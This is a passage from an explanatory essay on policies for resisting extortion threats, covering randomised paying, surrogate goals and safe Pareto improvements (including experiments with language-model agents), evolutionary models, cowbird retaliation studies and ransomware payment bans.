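The right side equals the share of payers a blind threatener needs. A single target can therefore protect itself by paying with a probability slightly below that share. The probability should not equal the share, because a threatener who expects to break even has no reason to hold back. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post used the word "pirates" for agents who choose the worse outcome for others when their own payoff is the same either way.

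The post's main example is a game of chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100. If only one driver swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. A fair solution is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. A driver who instead commits to going straight gets 3 more than this if the other swerves and 102 less if they crash, so he does better than the coin toss only if the other swerves more than 102/105 of the time, or just over 97%. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss would give him. The driver who swerves 97% of the time averages about −4 against a committed driver, compared with −100 if he never swerved.

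In the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, so the limit is slightly above 99.9%. If the target pays 99.9% of the time, the blackmailer loses $1 on average, which is just enough to deter her if she is responsive. Against a blackmailer who commits unconditionally, this target loses $1,999 on average, about twice as much as one who always pays but far less than the $1,000,000 lost by one who always refuses.

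In the earlier example, with 998 responsive blackmailers and two unconditional committers, always paying cost $1 million in total and always refusing cost $2 million. Paying 99.9% of the time costs about $4,000. This policy is cheaper than always paying until committers make up about half of the blackmailers, whereas always refusing is cheaper only while they make up less than one in a thousand.

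The target also doesn't need to know why an adversary committed itself. It can give imitators and natural committers the same answer, since an imitator who understands the policy expects to lose by committing. If the target were sure it faced a natural committer, it would do better to pay every time, but the Mechanical Blackmail target gives up only $999 on average by not making that exception.

### When the permitted chance of paying is small

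The policy works so well in this case because carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer so much. If it cost her only $10, the target could pay at most about 1% of the time and would be little better off than a refuser. Unfortunately, the permitted chance of paying is smallest when the ratio of the threatener's possible gain to its possible loss is highest, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a high ratio among the conditions for extortion to work well.

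The table applies the policy to two of the earlier groups of adversaries, with a payment of $100,000 and a harm of $500,000. It assumes the target pays as often as it can while still deterring the responsive threateners.

| Threatener's execution cost | Target pays just under | Loss with 75 responsive, 15 unconditional, 10 payment-proof | Loss with 60 responsive, 30 unconditional, 10 payment-proof |
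|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $12.5m | $19.9m |
| $50,000 | 33% | $10.8m | $16.3m |
| $300,000 | 75% | $8.8m | $11.8m |
| Always refuse | 0% | $12.5m | $20m |
| Always pay | 100% | $15m | $15m |

In the 60, 30 and 10 group, paying at random beats always paying only if carrying out the threat would cost the threatener more than about $83,000. Below that, the target can't pay often enough to make up for the harm it suffers when it refuses.

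The target also has to know the threatener's payoffs fairly well. If it pays 99.9% of the time because it thinks the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 if refused, but she would lose only $500,000, she gains an average of $499 from each threat. A cautious target could pay 99% of the time, which would deter any blackmailer who stood to lose more than $99,000 but raise the target's average loss against a committer to $10,990, still far less than the cost of refusing. A target that knows nothing about the payoffs has to fall back on always refusing, as the post advises.

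Threateners must also believe that the target really randomizes. Like a target that always refuses, it needs a binding commitment or a theory like FDT, or it will pay even when the random number means it should refuse. A record of past decisions won't easily convince anyone. A target that pays 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of paying 1,000 threats in a row, and most observers will think it always pays. Governments and companies would also have trouble explaining that they had let a random number decide whether to save somebody.

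People seem to follow a harsher version of this rule. In experiments that *Ultimatum game* cites, responders accepted 79% of offers of $4 out of $10, close to the 83% limit. But they accepted only 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers, where the limits are 71% and 56%. The article suggests that this may make sense if some other responders accept low offers too often. A responder who accepts 70% of $3 offers limits the proposer to an average of $4.90. But if more than one responder in 14 instead accepts 90% of them, a proposer who can't tell responders apart will average more than $5 by offering everyone $3, so even responders who keep to the limit will get low offers.

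### Paying and then imposing a cost

Instead of sometimes refusing, a target can make sure that the threatener doesn't profit from being paid. In an online discussion of blackmail, one participant described roughly estimating what the blackmailer could gain, then causing the blackmailer a loss of about the same size. That can mean telling the blackmailer's acquaintances what is going on, or threatening a lawsuit and being willing to spend enough on it that the blackmailer ends up losing money.

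Another participant doubted that anyone could do this in practice. A blackmailer's lawyers may work for a share of the proceeds, in which case the lawsuit costs him nothing, and the target cannot know what he agreed with them. A damaged reputation is also hard to value in dollars. Other people may notice only that the target sometimes pays, and keep blackmailing it. The first participant replied that the target could use conservative estimates and leave a large margin for error.

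Unlike paying at random, paying and then suing the extortionist can eliminate his gain without the target risking its shop, so it can deter even someone who needs only a box of matches to make his threat. But the target has to know who the extortionist is and be able to reach him after paying, without provoking him into burning the shop. By then a lawsuit may only cost the target more money, so the target has to commit to suing beforehand, just as the extortionist had to commit to his threat.

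### Surrogate goals

A target may also be able to change what it is threatened with. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra goal that is meaningless in itself, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the agent cares enough about this goal, someone who would have threatened to kill it may threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent then refuses, the threatener makes the sphere and nobody dies.

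People can't easily make themselves dread platinum spheres, so the proposal is mainly about AI systems. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a more practical example. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent, and Alice says she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the adverts. Carrying out either threat would lose Alice $100, and both are equally likely to work, so she can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

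A surrogate goal benefits an agent only when the agent refuses to pay. If the agent always pays, threateners who keep their word never carry out their threats, so a surrogate goal would gain it nothing against them. The goal isn't meant to make the agent pay less often, and Baumann accepts that the agent may still lose resources to extortion.

Baumann gives several conditions for the idea to work. The goal mustn't interfere with the agent's ordinary behavior, so he chooses something as rare as a sphere of a particular size. Threateners must believe the agent really cares about it. The goal should also leave threats about as attractive to make as before. Otherwise the agent might receive more threats or, if threats became less attractive, threateners might punish it for adopting the goal by attacking what it originally cared about.

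These conditions can conflict. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that observers learn what an agent values partly by watching what it does, but an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal hardly ever acts on it. Private information also causes problems. If Alice can secretly get the $100 of adverts for $80, she will prefer to threaten the adverts. Bob could make his agent take the burning of $70 as seriously as the adverts, but then threatening him becomes cheaper for everyone.

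Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers for each and compared how often a model gave in to the burning of money with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. Their methods included:

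- instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a separate conversation that never mentions surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step procedure was slightly worse, and simple instructions were much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' behavior by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

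The results show that a designer can get this behavior from a model fairly easily, at least when the model only has to choose whether to give in. The experiment used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may well do better. But nobody played Alice, so the experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it, and the whole idea depends on that. The researchers also had to adjust their instructions because some models hardly ever gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

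### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert or keep its army for defense. The payoffs are:

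| | Other country demands | Other country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and neither knows what the commissions will do. The countries could agree to leave their armies at home and send only their leaders to make any demands. They would also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. The commissions would then face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Choices that would have led to war would now lead only to a harmless argument between the leaders in the desert.

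If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions are more aggressive, the gain is larger. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or predict who will get it. This is an advantage over a fair split, which may not tempt a country that expects the other to back down.

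The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions seem mild, but the countries also need a good way to bind themselves. A country that secretly kept its army could take the desert from one that had given its army up, for payoffs of 5 and −5. So each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones. The commissions must also keep treating a harmless clash as a war. If they went by the real payoffs, demanding the desert would always be better than refraining, and both would demand it.

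Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that such agreements are possible in many more games if the players can also pay each other. In one version of chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9. Under the agreement, the drivers choose symbolic moves, which determine their real moves and payments. If both choose the symbolic version of going straight, each gets −2 instead of −9, and every other result is at least as good for both drivers as in the original game. In randomly generated games, improvements were more frequent and larger with payments than with earlier methods.

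Agents can also wait until their demands clash before looking for a better outcome. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each agent submits a program that bargains as it otherwise would, but proposes a less harmful outcome if the programs reach a conflict. If the proposals match, both programs accept that outcome. For example, two AI systems that would have fought with doomsday devices might still fight, but without the devices.

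Making conflict safer may encourage everyone to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, treats this as an open problem in its April 2026 research agenda. An agent has reason to join an agreement to make conflict safer only if joining won't lead the other side to raise its demands. The group considers two ways to make this condition more precise. The first is that an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part, and the second is that they must not depend on whether the agent expects it to. Surrogate goals may meet the stricter standard only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, while it still has something to lose from a threat.

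The group expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available to approve one. The group's agenda includes tests of how current models reason about safe Pareto improvements, theoretical work on agents' incentives, and benchmarks to show which parts of the research can be done by AI systems. The group reports, though only from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

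### Which adversaries the policies work against

The next table gives a target's average loss from each adversary. As before, the payment is $100,000 and the harm is $500,000. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener $300,000. Imposing a $100,000 cost on the threatener is assumed to cost the target the same amount, and in the rows with a surrogate goal, unconditional committers are assumed to threaten the surrogate.

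| Policy | Responsive threatener | Unconditional committer | Payment-proof attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay just under 75% of the time | $0 | $200,000 | $575,000 |
| Pay, then impose a cost | $0 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Always refuse, with a surrogate goal | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Pay just under 75% of the time, with a surrogate goal | $0 | $75,000 | $575,000 |

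Refusing threats and penalizing those who make them both deter only responsive threateners. Against a committer, a penalty only adds to the target's losses, and the target would have done better to pay. Paying at random doesn't deter committers either, but it limits the losses they cause a target that wants to deter everyone else.

Surrogate goals look best in the table, but they help only against committers who give the target some attention. A gang leader who has resolved to threaten every shopkeeper, whether or not they will pay, may still choose each threat based on what the shopkeeper cares about, so he could be persuaded to threaten the surrogate. A program that somebody set up years ago to destroy files can't switch to the surrogate, and an arsonist who loves fires wouldn't want to. A safe Pareto improvement that needs both sides' agreement is even harder to reach with a committer,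 because he must agree to it before committing to a particular harm.

Surrogate goals also leave threats as profitable as before, so a target that pays committers will attract just as many imitators with a surrogate goal as without one. To discourage them, the target has to combine the surrogate goal with a policy that makes threats unprofitable, such as paying at random, and keep to that policy even when only a platinum sphere is at stake.

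## How threateners change as refusal spreads

The threshold for refusing is based on a fixed mix of adversaries, but that mix can change as refusal spreads. A small model with invented payoffs shows how this can happen.

### From blind threats to selective ones

Suppose a share *x* of targets refuse and the rest pay. A threat costs 1 to make, a target that gives in hands over 10, and carrying out a threat costs a further 2. A blind threatener threatens everyone. It gains 9 from each payer and loses 3 on each refuser, so it earns an average per target of

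9(1 − x) − 3x = 9 − 12x.

A selective threatener pays 1 to inspect each target and then threatens only the payers, which earns it

9(1 − x) − 1 = 8 − 9x.

| Share of targets that refuse | Blind threatener earns | Selective threatener earns | Best choice for a profit-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | Threaten everyone |
| 1/3 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 | Inspect first |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | Inspect first |
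| 8/9 | −1.67 | 0 | Inspect first or leave |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | Leave |

While refusers are rare, inspecting every target to avoid them costs gangs more than it saves. Once a third of targets refuse, inspection pays for itself, and it keeps extortion profitable until eight in nine refuse. If inspecting a target cost more than 2.25, it would never be worthwhile, and gangs would threaten everyone until three-quarters of targets refused, then stop.

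Threats made from spite, from belief in a cause or by a malfunctioning program don't depend on expected profit. Suppose 1,000 targets each meet one adversary a year, and 950 of the adversaries want money while the other 50 would make threats even if they knew the target would refuse.

| Share of targets that refuse | Threats a year | Share of threats from committers | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
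| 0% | 1,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 50% | 525 | 9.5% | 25 |
| 80% | 240 | 21% | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | 100% | 45 |

As refusal spreads, threats become rarer, but a larger share of them come from people whom refusal can't deter. The number of threats carried out, meaning shops burned, is a misleading measure of how well refusal is working. It peaks just before gangs start to inspect their targets, then falls sharply. It rises again from 25 to 45 as the share of refusers grows from 50% to 90%, even though the number of threats made falls by nine-tenths over the same range.

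### Who bears the cost

Suppose the payment is 10, as before, and the harm is 50. While fewer than a third of targets refuse, every target receives a threat each year whether or not it refuses, so a payer loses 10 a year and a refuser loses 50.

Other targets may benefit, however. Each refuser costs a blind gang 12, the 9 it would have earned plus the 3 it loses. If some gangs have other ways to make money, a few will leave long before threats become unprofitable. For example, if gangs' potential earnings elsewhere are spread evenly between 0 and 9, about 13% of gangs will leave when a tenth of targets refuse. Payers then receive fewer threats, while the refusers who drove those gangs away still suffer the harm whenever a remaining gang targets them.

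Refusal at this stage is what economists call a public good. Targets benefit from it whether or not they refuse themselves, so each would like others to do it. If a third of the targets agreed to start refusing together and the gangs noticed at once, each refuser would lose an average of only 2.5 a year, from the remaining committers, instead of 10. But if the gangs took a year to notice, each refuser would lose an extra 40 in that year and need more than five years to recover it.

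Once gangs inspect their targets, a payer still loses 10 a year but a refuser loses 2.5, so targets now have a selfish reason to become refusers. This holds until eight-ninths of them refuse and the gangs leave. A payer then meets only the committers and loses 0.5 a year, while a refuser still loses 2.5, so each target does best by being willing to pay while others' refusal keeps the gangs away. If too many do this, the gangs come back. A government could stop this free-riding by banning payments, though gangs might move on to targets outside the ban.

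Targets and threateners reach equilibrium when eight-ninths of targets refuse and 200 of the 950 profit-seekers are still active. Those 200 and the 50 committers would all threaten a target that pays, so the unconditional share is 50 in 250, or 20%. This equals the payment divided by the harm, which is the threshold from the fixed mix. The number of active profit-seekers adjusts until a target loses the same amount, 2.5 a year, whether it pays or refuses.

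The balance may not last, because gangs and targets both take time to react. Many gangs may return after refusal declines, and targets may then refuse more than they need to. If refusal fell below a third, the gangs would stop inspecting and the remaining refusers would lose their protection. If 250 of the 1,000 adversaries were committers, refusal wouldn't spread by itself, because a refuser would lose 12.5 a year even if every profit-seeker left it alone.

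### How refusers survive

The model doesn't explain where the early refusers come from or why they don't die out. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied both questions using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common, through breeding or imitation.

Skyrms's *Commitment* (2012) begins with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will set off a vast nuclear explosion if an enemy attacks or anybody tampers with it. The protection against tampering prevents its builders from changing their minds. Modular rationality requires every part of a plan to be worth carrying out if the occasion for it arises. Without a machine, a threat like this fails that test, and so do the threats that Schelling thought needed a commitment.

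Natural selection doesn't apply this test, because a strategy suffers only from choices that its followers actually face. In *Fairness and commitment* (2014), a chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms illustrates this with a simplified ultimatum game. Proposers demand either 5 or 9 parts out of ten, and responders have a rule for accepting or rejecting each demand. Everyone plays both roles, which makes eight strategies possible. Four of them matter here:

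- Gamesmen demand 9 and accept anything.
- Fairmen demand 5, accept 5 and reject 9.
- Easy Riders demand 5 and accept anything.
- Mad Dogs demand 9, accept a demand for 9 and reject a demand for 5.

If all eight strategies start out equally common, the Fairmen die out and the population ends up with about 87% Gamesmen and 13% Mad Dogs. The Mad Dogs foolishly reject even splits, but this does them no harm once nobody offers one. If Fairmen start at 30% and the other strategies at 10% each, greedy demands disappear instead, and the population ends up with nearly two-thirds Fairmen and the rest Easy Riders. The Fairmen survive for the same reason as the Mad Dogs, because once nobody makes greedy demands, they never have to give up a small share to punish one.

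Refusers need to be common enough at the start to make greedy demands unprofitable before their own losses eliminate them, and they need such demands to stay rare afterwards. Suppose 1% of proposers go on demanding 9, by mistake or because new Gamesmen keep appearing. Fairmen then lose an average of 0.01 per offer compared with Easy Riders, and this small but lasting loss slowly shrinks their numbers. Demanding 9 becomes profitable again once more than five-ninths of responders accept it, so fairness lasts only while at least four-ninths of the population are Fairmen. Unconditional committers could gradually reduce a population of refusers in the same way.

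Something therefore has to replace the refusers who are lost. New ones could appear by mutation or upbringing, or refusing could start to benefit refusers overall. In the ultimatum game, refusing becomes beneficial when proposers can see a responder's past behavior, because they then make better offers to known refusers, just as selective threateners leave known refusers alone. *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025) reports that researchers have established stable outcomes in which proposers offer fairly equal shares and responders reject low offers, so refusal can last under suitable conditions.

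People may also refuse because they want to. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* builds on the economist Robert Frank's suggestion that moral feelings evolved because they commit people to acts that would otherwise be irrational. Schwarz's proud blackmail victim, for example, would rather be ruined than pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz recommends Skyrms's book for an account of how such preferences could evolve. On this view, early refusers may simply be angry, and needn't be altruists or follow an unusual decision theory.

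### Birds that punish refusal

Cuckoos and cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. Some hosts throw the foreign eggs out, but many accept them even when the eggs look nothing like the hosts' own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that hosts might accept the eggs because the parasites destroy the nests of those that don't. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

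The biologist Manuel Soler tested the idea by taking cuckoo eggs out of magpie nests. When he checked the nests several days later, more than half had been destroyed and several others contained smashed eggs and injured chicks, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*.

*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) describes an experiment that could identify the culprits more reliably. Hoover and Robinson had been studying prothonotary warblers, small songbirds that nest in holes, in the swamp forests of southern Illinois. Nest boxes on greased poles kept out the usual predators, and over 95% of the nests in them succeeded. In 2002 they removed brown-headed cowbird eggs from 50 of these nests for another study, and only 60% of those succeeded.

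Over the next four years, they assigned 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair of warblers, to five groups. A 44 mm wide entrance admitted both warblers and cowbirds, while a 32 mm wide entrance kept the cowbirds out.

| Cowbird egg | Cowbirds' access to the nest | Nests | Nests attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed it | Always | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | Always | 72 | 20% |
| Researchers left it | Always | 32 | 6% |
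| Researchers removed it | Only until incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

The evidence that cowbirds attacked the warblers' nests is circumstantial but strong. In an attack, most or all of the warblers' eggs were broken or missing. Taking out the cowbird's egg raised the risk of attack from 6% to 56%, but only if cowbirds could still get in. This makes it unlikely that the warblers had abandoned their nests because of the disturbance. Nothing attacked 17 nests that cowbirds could enter but that the warblers had started after cowbirds had stopped laying for the year.

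Retaliation can't explain the 20% attack rate on nests that never had a cowbird egg, because those hosts hadn't rejected anything. Biologists attribute these attacks to farming, in which a cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it destroys the eggs so that the hosts start again and give it another chance. If farming were the only cause, nests with a removed egg would have been attacked about as often as nests that never had one. The gap between 56% and 20% is therefore the best evidence for retaliation.

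Cowbirds also seem to profit from retaliating. Hoover and Robinson followed 20 host females that built a new nest after an attack, and cowbirds laid in 85% of the new nests, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period. Like the arsonist who enjoys fires, a cowbird gains by carrying out its threat, so by Schelling's test it is giving a warning, and refusal alone wouldn't drive it away.

That benefit depends on the host accepting the next egg. Prothonotary warblers always accept, and the researchers ejected the eggs themselves. The experiment therefore measured the penalty for refusing but did not show that hosts accept because of it.

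### Hosts that give in after punishment

Early critics of the mafia hypothesis said retaliation wasted effort, since destroying a nest doesn't bring back the parasite's ejected egg. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) answers that retaliation may benefit the parasite's later eggs if the host learns from it.

Their simpler model has three types of host. Accepters raise any foreign egg, rejecters never do, and conditional accepters reject the first egg but accept the next one if the parasite has destroyed their nest. After a rejection, parasites either retaliate and return to the same host or move on. The researchers assume that retaliation takes effort, so in their numerical example retaliators lay 18 eggs a season and other parasites lay 20.

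Retaliation benefits parasites only because some hosts yield to it. If every host is an accepter, retaliators succeed with 18 eggs and other parasites with all 20. If every host is a conditional accepter, retaliators lose one egg at each nest but have the next one accepted, so they succeed with nine, while other parasites succeed with none. If every host is a rejecter, no parasite reproduces.

With no rejecters, and a share *y* of hosts accepting at once, the expected successes are

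20y for other parasites and 18 / (2 − y) for retaliators.

Retaliators do better as long as *y* is below about 68%. Hosts do better to accept the first foreign egg at once if more than half of the parasites they meet are retaliators. This assumes that a host loses one of its own young by raising a foreign chick, and one by starting a second clutch. Compared with accepting, rejecting the first egg then saves one young if the parasite moves on, but loses one more if it retaliates.

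These thresholds make the population cycle. When few parasites retaliate, conditional accepters do best and spread. Retaliators then spread at their expense, which makes it better for hosts to accept at once. Once most hosts do so, parasites that don't retaliate take over again. The model has a point at which all the types balance, but any small disturbance moves the population further away from it.

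A conditional accepter behaves like a target that refuses until it is sure the threatener is committed and then gives in. In this model, an individual host that follows this policy does at least as well as one that always rejects, whatever the parasites do. But the policy also makes retaliation worthwhile for the parasites. If every host kept rejecting, retaliators would gain nothing by destroying nests, yet any one host would do better to give in after losing its nest. This is the same free-riding problem as before, and it can arise without the birds understanding it.

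Abou Chakra and colleagues also simulated a larger model with 1,000 hosts and 50 parasites, in which parasites could retaliate without returning or return without retaliating. Both types stayed rare. Spite doesn't last in the model because parasites that punish without benefiting leave fewer offspring. The spiteful human threateners who remain after the profit-seekers leave face less of this pressure, since few of them make a living from threats.

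Putting retaliators at a greater disadvantage can make them more common. If retaliators lay fewer eggs, a given egg is less likely to be theirs, so the host has more reason to reject it. More rejection makes retaliation more useful, which raises the share of retaliators at the balance point. This is only a tendency, because the population doesn't settle there, but it is a reason not to assume that putting threateners at a greater disadvantage will always reduce their share.

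### Objections and later findings

Hauber (2014), in *Mafia or Farmer*, used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, retaliation can benefit parasites, but accepting their eggs never leaves a host better off than rejecting them. If a parasite destroys a host's nest, the host builds another, which is no more likely than any other nest to receive a parasite's egg. For example, if parasites lay in 36% of nests, a host that rejects an egg and loses its nest has a 64% chance of raising its next brood without a parasite, while a host that accepts the egg has no such chance.

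Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, object that retaliators come back to the hosts they have punished. The 85% figure from Illinois supports them. But in Hauber's model the host loses nothing by nesting again, so even a parasite that always returned would only make rejecting as bad as accepting. How much a host loses by starting again therefore matters too. Hoover and Robinson found that nests with the cowbird egg removed produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where it stayed, but they counted one nest per pair rather than the whole season, so their experiment doesn't establish how much of that loss a second attempt makes up.

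When Abou Chakra and colleagues added farming parasites to their model, the cycles continued, with farmers sometimes replacing the parasites that don't destroy nests. Farming didn't encourage hosts to accept eggs, because a farmer destroys the nest before laying and doesn't punish the host for ejecting the egg later, so accepting it makes the host no safer. The cycles stopped when recognizing and ejecting an egg reduced a host's fitness at least as much as raising the chick did. Hosts then accepted every egg, and parasites had no need to retaliate.

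Field evidence since 2007 has been less favorable to the mafia hypothesis. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) analyzed records of dark-eyed juncos, another songbird, from a research station in Virginia. Researchers there had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The juncos raised young more often when the cowbird egg was removed, and those nests did about as well as the 1,539 that never had one.

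This wasn't a designed experiment. Cowbirds also reached the area only in the 1960s, so retaliation may not have had time to evolve there. The juncos also had little to gain from accepting. Only five of the 46 nests where the egg stayed produced even one young junco that survived to leave the nest. Retaliation can't make acceptance worthwhile for a host that loses nearly everything by accepting, just as a target has no reason to pay a sum as large as the threatened harm.

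Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be limited to certain places or even to certain cowbirds. They point out that some hosts, such as gray catbirds and American robins, regularly eject cowbird eggs, which would be surprising if retaliation were widespread. The magpie evidence is also limited. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* mentions that researchers found no sign of revenge when they replaced newly hatched cuckoos with magpie chicks.

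The latest observations are of farming. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo Toward the Silver‐Eared Mesia*, filmed a cuckoo in southwestern China throwing three chicks out of a nest within ten seconds and flying off without eating them. At another nest, a cuckoo carried off a chick, which crawled back. Neither nest had contained a cuckoo's egg while the researchers were watching, so there was no refusal to punish. Two nests can't show how common the behavior is, but they suggest that not every destroyed nest is retaliation. A host that accepted its next foreign egg to appease such a cuckoo would be responding to a threat the cuckoo hadn't made.

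## Ransomware and bans on paying

Ransomware offers a way to test these ideas on human threateners, because governments have begun to forbid some victims from paying. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key. The attackers then offer to sell the key, usually for cryptocurrency. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so even victims with good backups have a reason to pay.

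### Who attacks and how they choose

In 2013, ransomware attackers typically infected many individual users and charged them all the same price, according to *Organised Cybercrime*, a paper from the London defence and security think tank RUSI. From 2016 they turned to organisations, where they could lock thousands of computers at once and demand much larger ransoms.

The most common business model is now ransomware-as-a-service, according to the British Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), which argues for restricting payments. One group supplies the software to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and give the group a cut of the ransoms. This splits the decision to threaten between people with different interests. An affiliate mainly wants money from the current victim, while the group that supplies the software also needs future victims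 to believe that paying works.

Most of the ransomware groups that target Britain want money and are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). But a gang that wants money may ignore any one victim's policy on paying. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) cites a British government assessment that attackers gain access to most victims without aiming at a particular organisation or industry. An attacker may search the internet for computers with a known flaw and learn only afterwards whose network he has entered.

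Once an attacker has broken into a network, he can be choosier about whom to extort. Breaking in may take little effort, but taking over the whole network, copying the files and negotiating a ransom can take days or weeks. Brokers who sell access to hacked networks commonly advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue. Buyers therefore seem to care whom they attack, though they may only be looking for victims who can afford a large ransom.

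Some attackers work for governments. Those who raise money for North Korea may respond to incentives much as ordinary gangs do. Others want to cause disruption and use a ransom demand as a disguise.

### NotPetya

NotPetya is the best-known example of such a disguise. On 27 June 2017, attackers released it through an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. It spread by itself through company networks and reached firms outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Infected computers displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Victims were supposed to pay, email the attackers an identification code from the screen, and then receive a decryption key.

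The code was a random string with no connection to the key, so the attackers couldn't have used it to unlock anything. The email provider also closed their account on the first day, so payers couldn't reach them. In 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

Whoever launched NotPetya would have attacked whether or not victims paid. A reputation for refusing wouldn't have protected a firm, and paying only added $300 to its losses. But victims couldn't know this on the first morning. Leaving aside any effect on future attackers, a firm that stood to lose $3 million would have been right to risk $300 if it saw even a 0.01% chance of getting its files back. Within a couple of days, researchers had examined the software and found that paying wouldn't recover the files, so firms that had waited could avoid paying.

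Victims of ordinary ransomware can often ask the attackers to decrypt a few files as a test. If the attackers succeed, they probably have a working key, but they might still take the money and stop answering.

Starinac (2025) suggests in *Public Sector Off Limits* that banning public bodies from paying would also make it easier to identify the states behind operations disguised as ransomware. Like any known refuser, a hospital that can't pay should suspect that its attacker is after sabotage rather than money. But if gangs don't know about the ban, they will go on attacking hospitals too, and investigators will learn little from the choice of target.

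### What victims get for their money

Nobody knows exactly how many victims pay. The Home Office used rates of 11%, 22% and 33% for its low, central and high estimates. The low rate was a security company's figure for Europe, and the central rate was just the midpoint of the other two. The high rate was the share of British victims who had engaged with one gang, LockBit, and some of them may have negotiated without paying.

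Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, reports that the share of its cases in which the victim paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. These victims sought professional help, so they may not be typical.

Organisations that pay a ransom seldom recover all their data. In a 2021 survey by the security company Sophos, those that had paid got back 65% of their data on average, and only 8% got back all of it.

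The Home Office also cites industry research on the total cost of an attack, excluding the ransom. In 2022, victims who paid lost $630,000 less on average than victims who didn't. In 2023 the gap fell to $110,000, with victims who paid losing $5.06 million on average and those who didn't losing $5.17 million. A firm that paid a $400,000 ransom to save $110,000 would have done better to refuse, even if its refusal deterred nobody.

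However, the comparison may understate the value of paying. Firms without usable backups have the most reason to pay, and they would probably have lost more than average by refusing. Some may have had no other way to survive.

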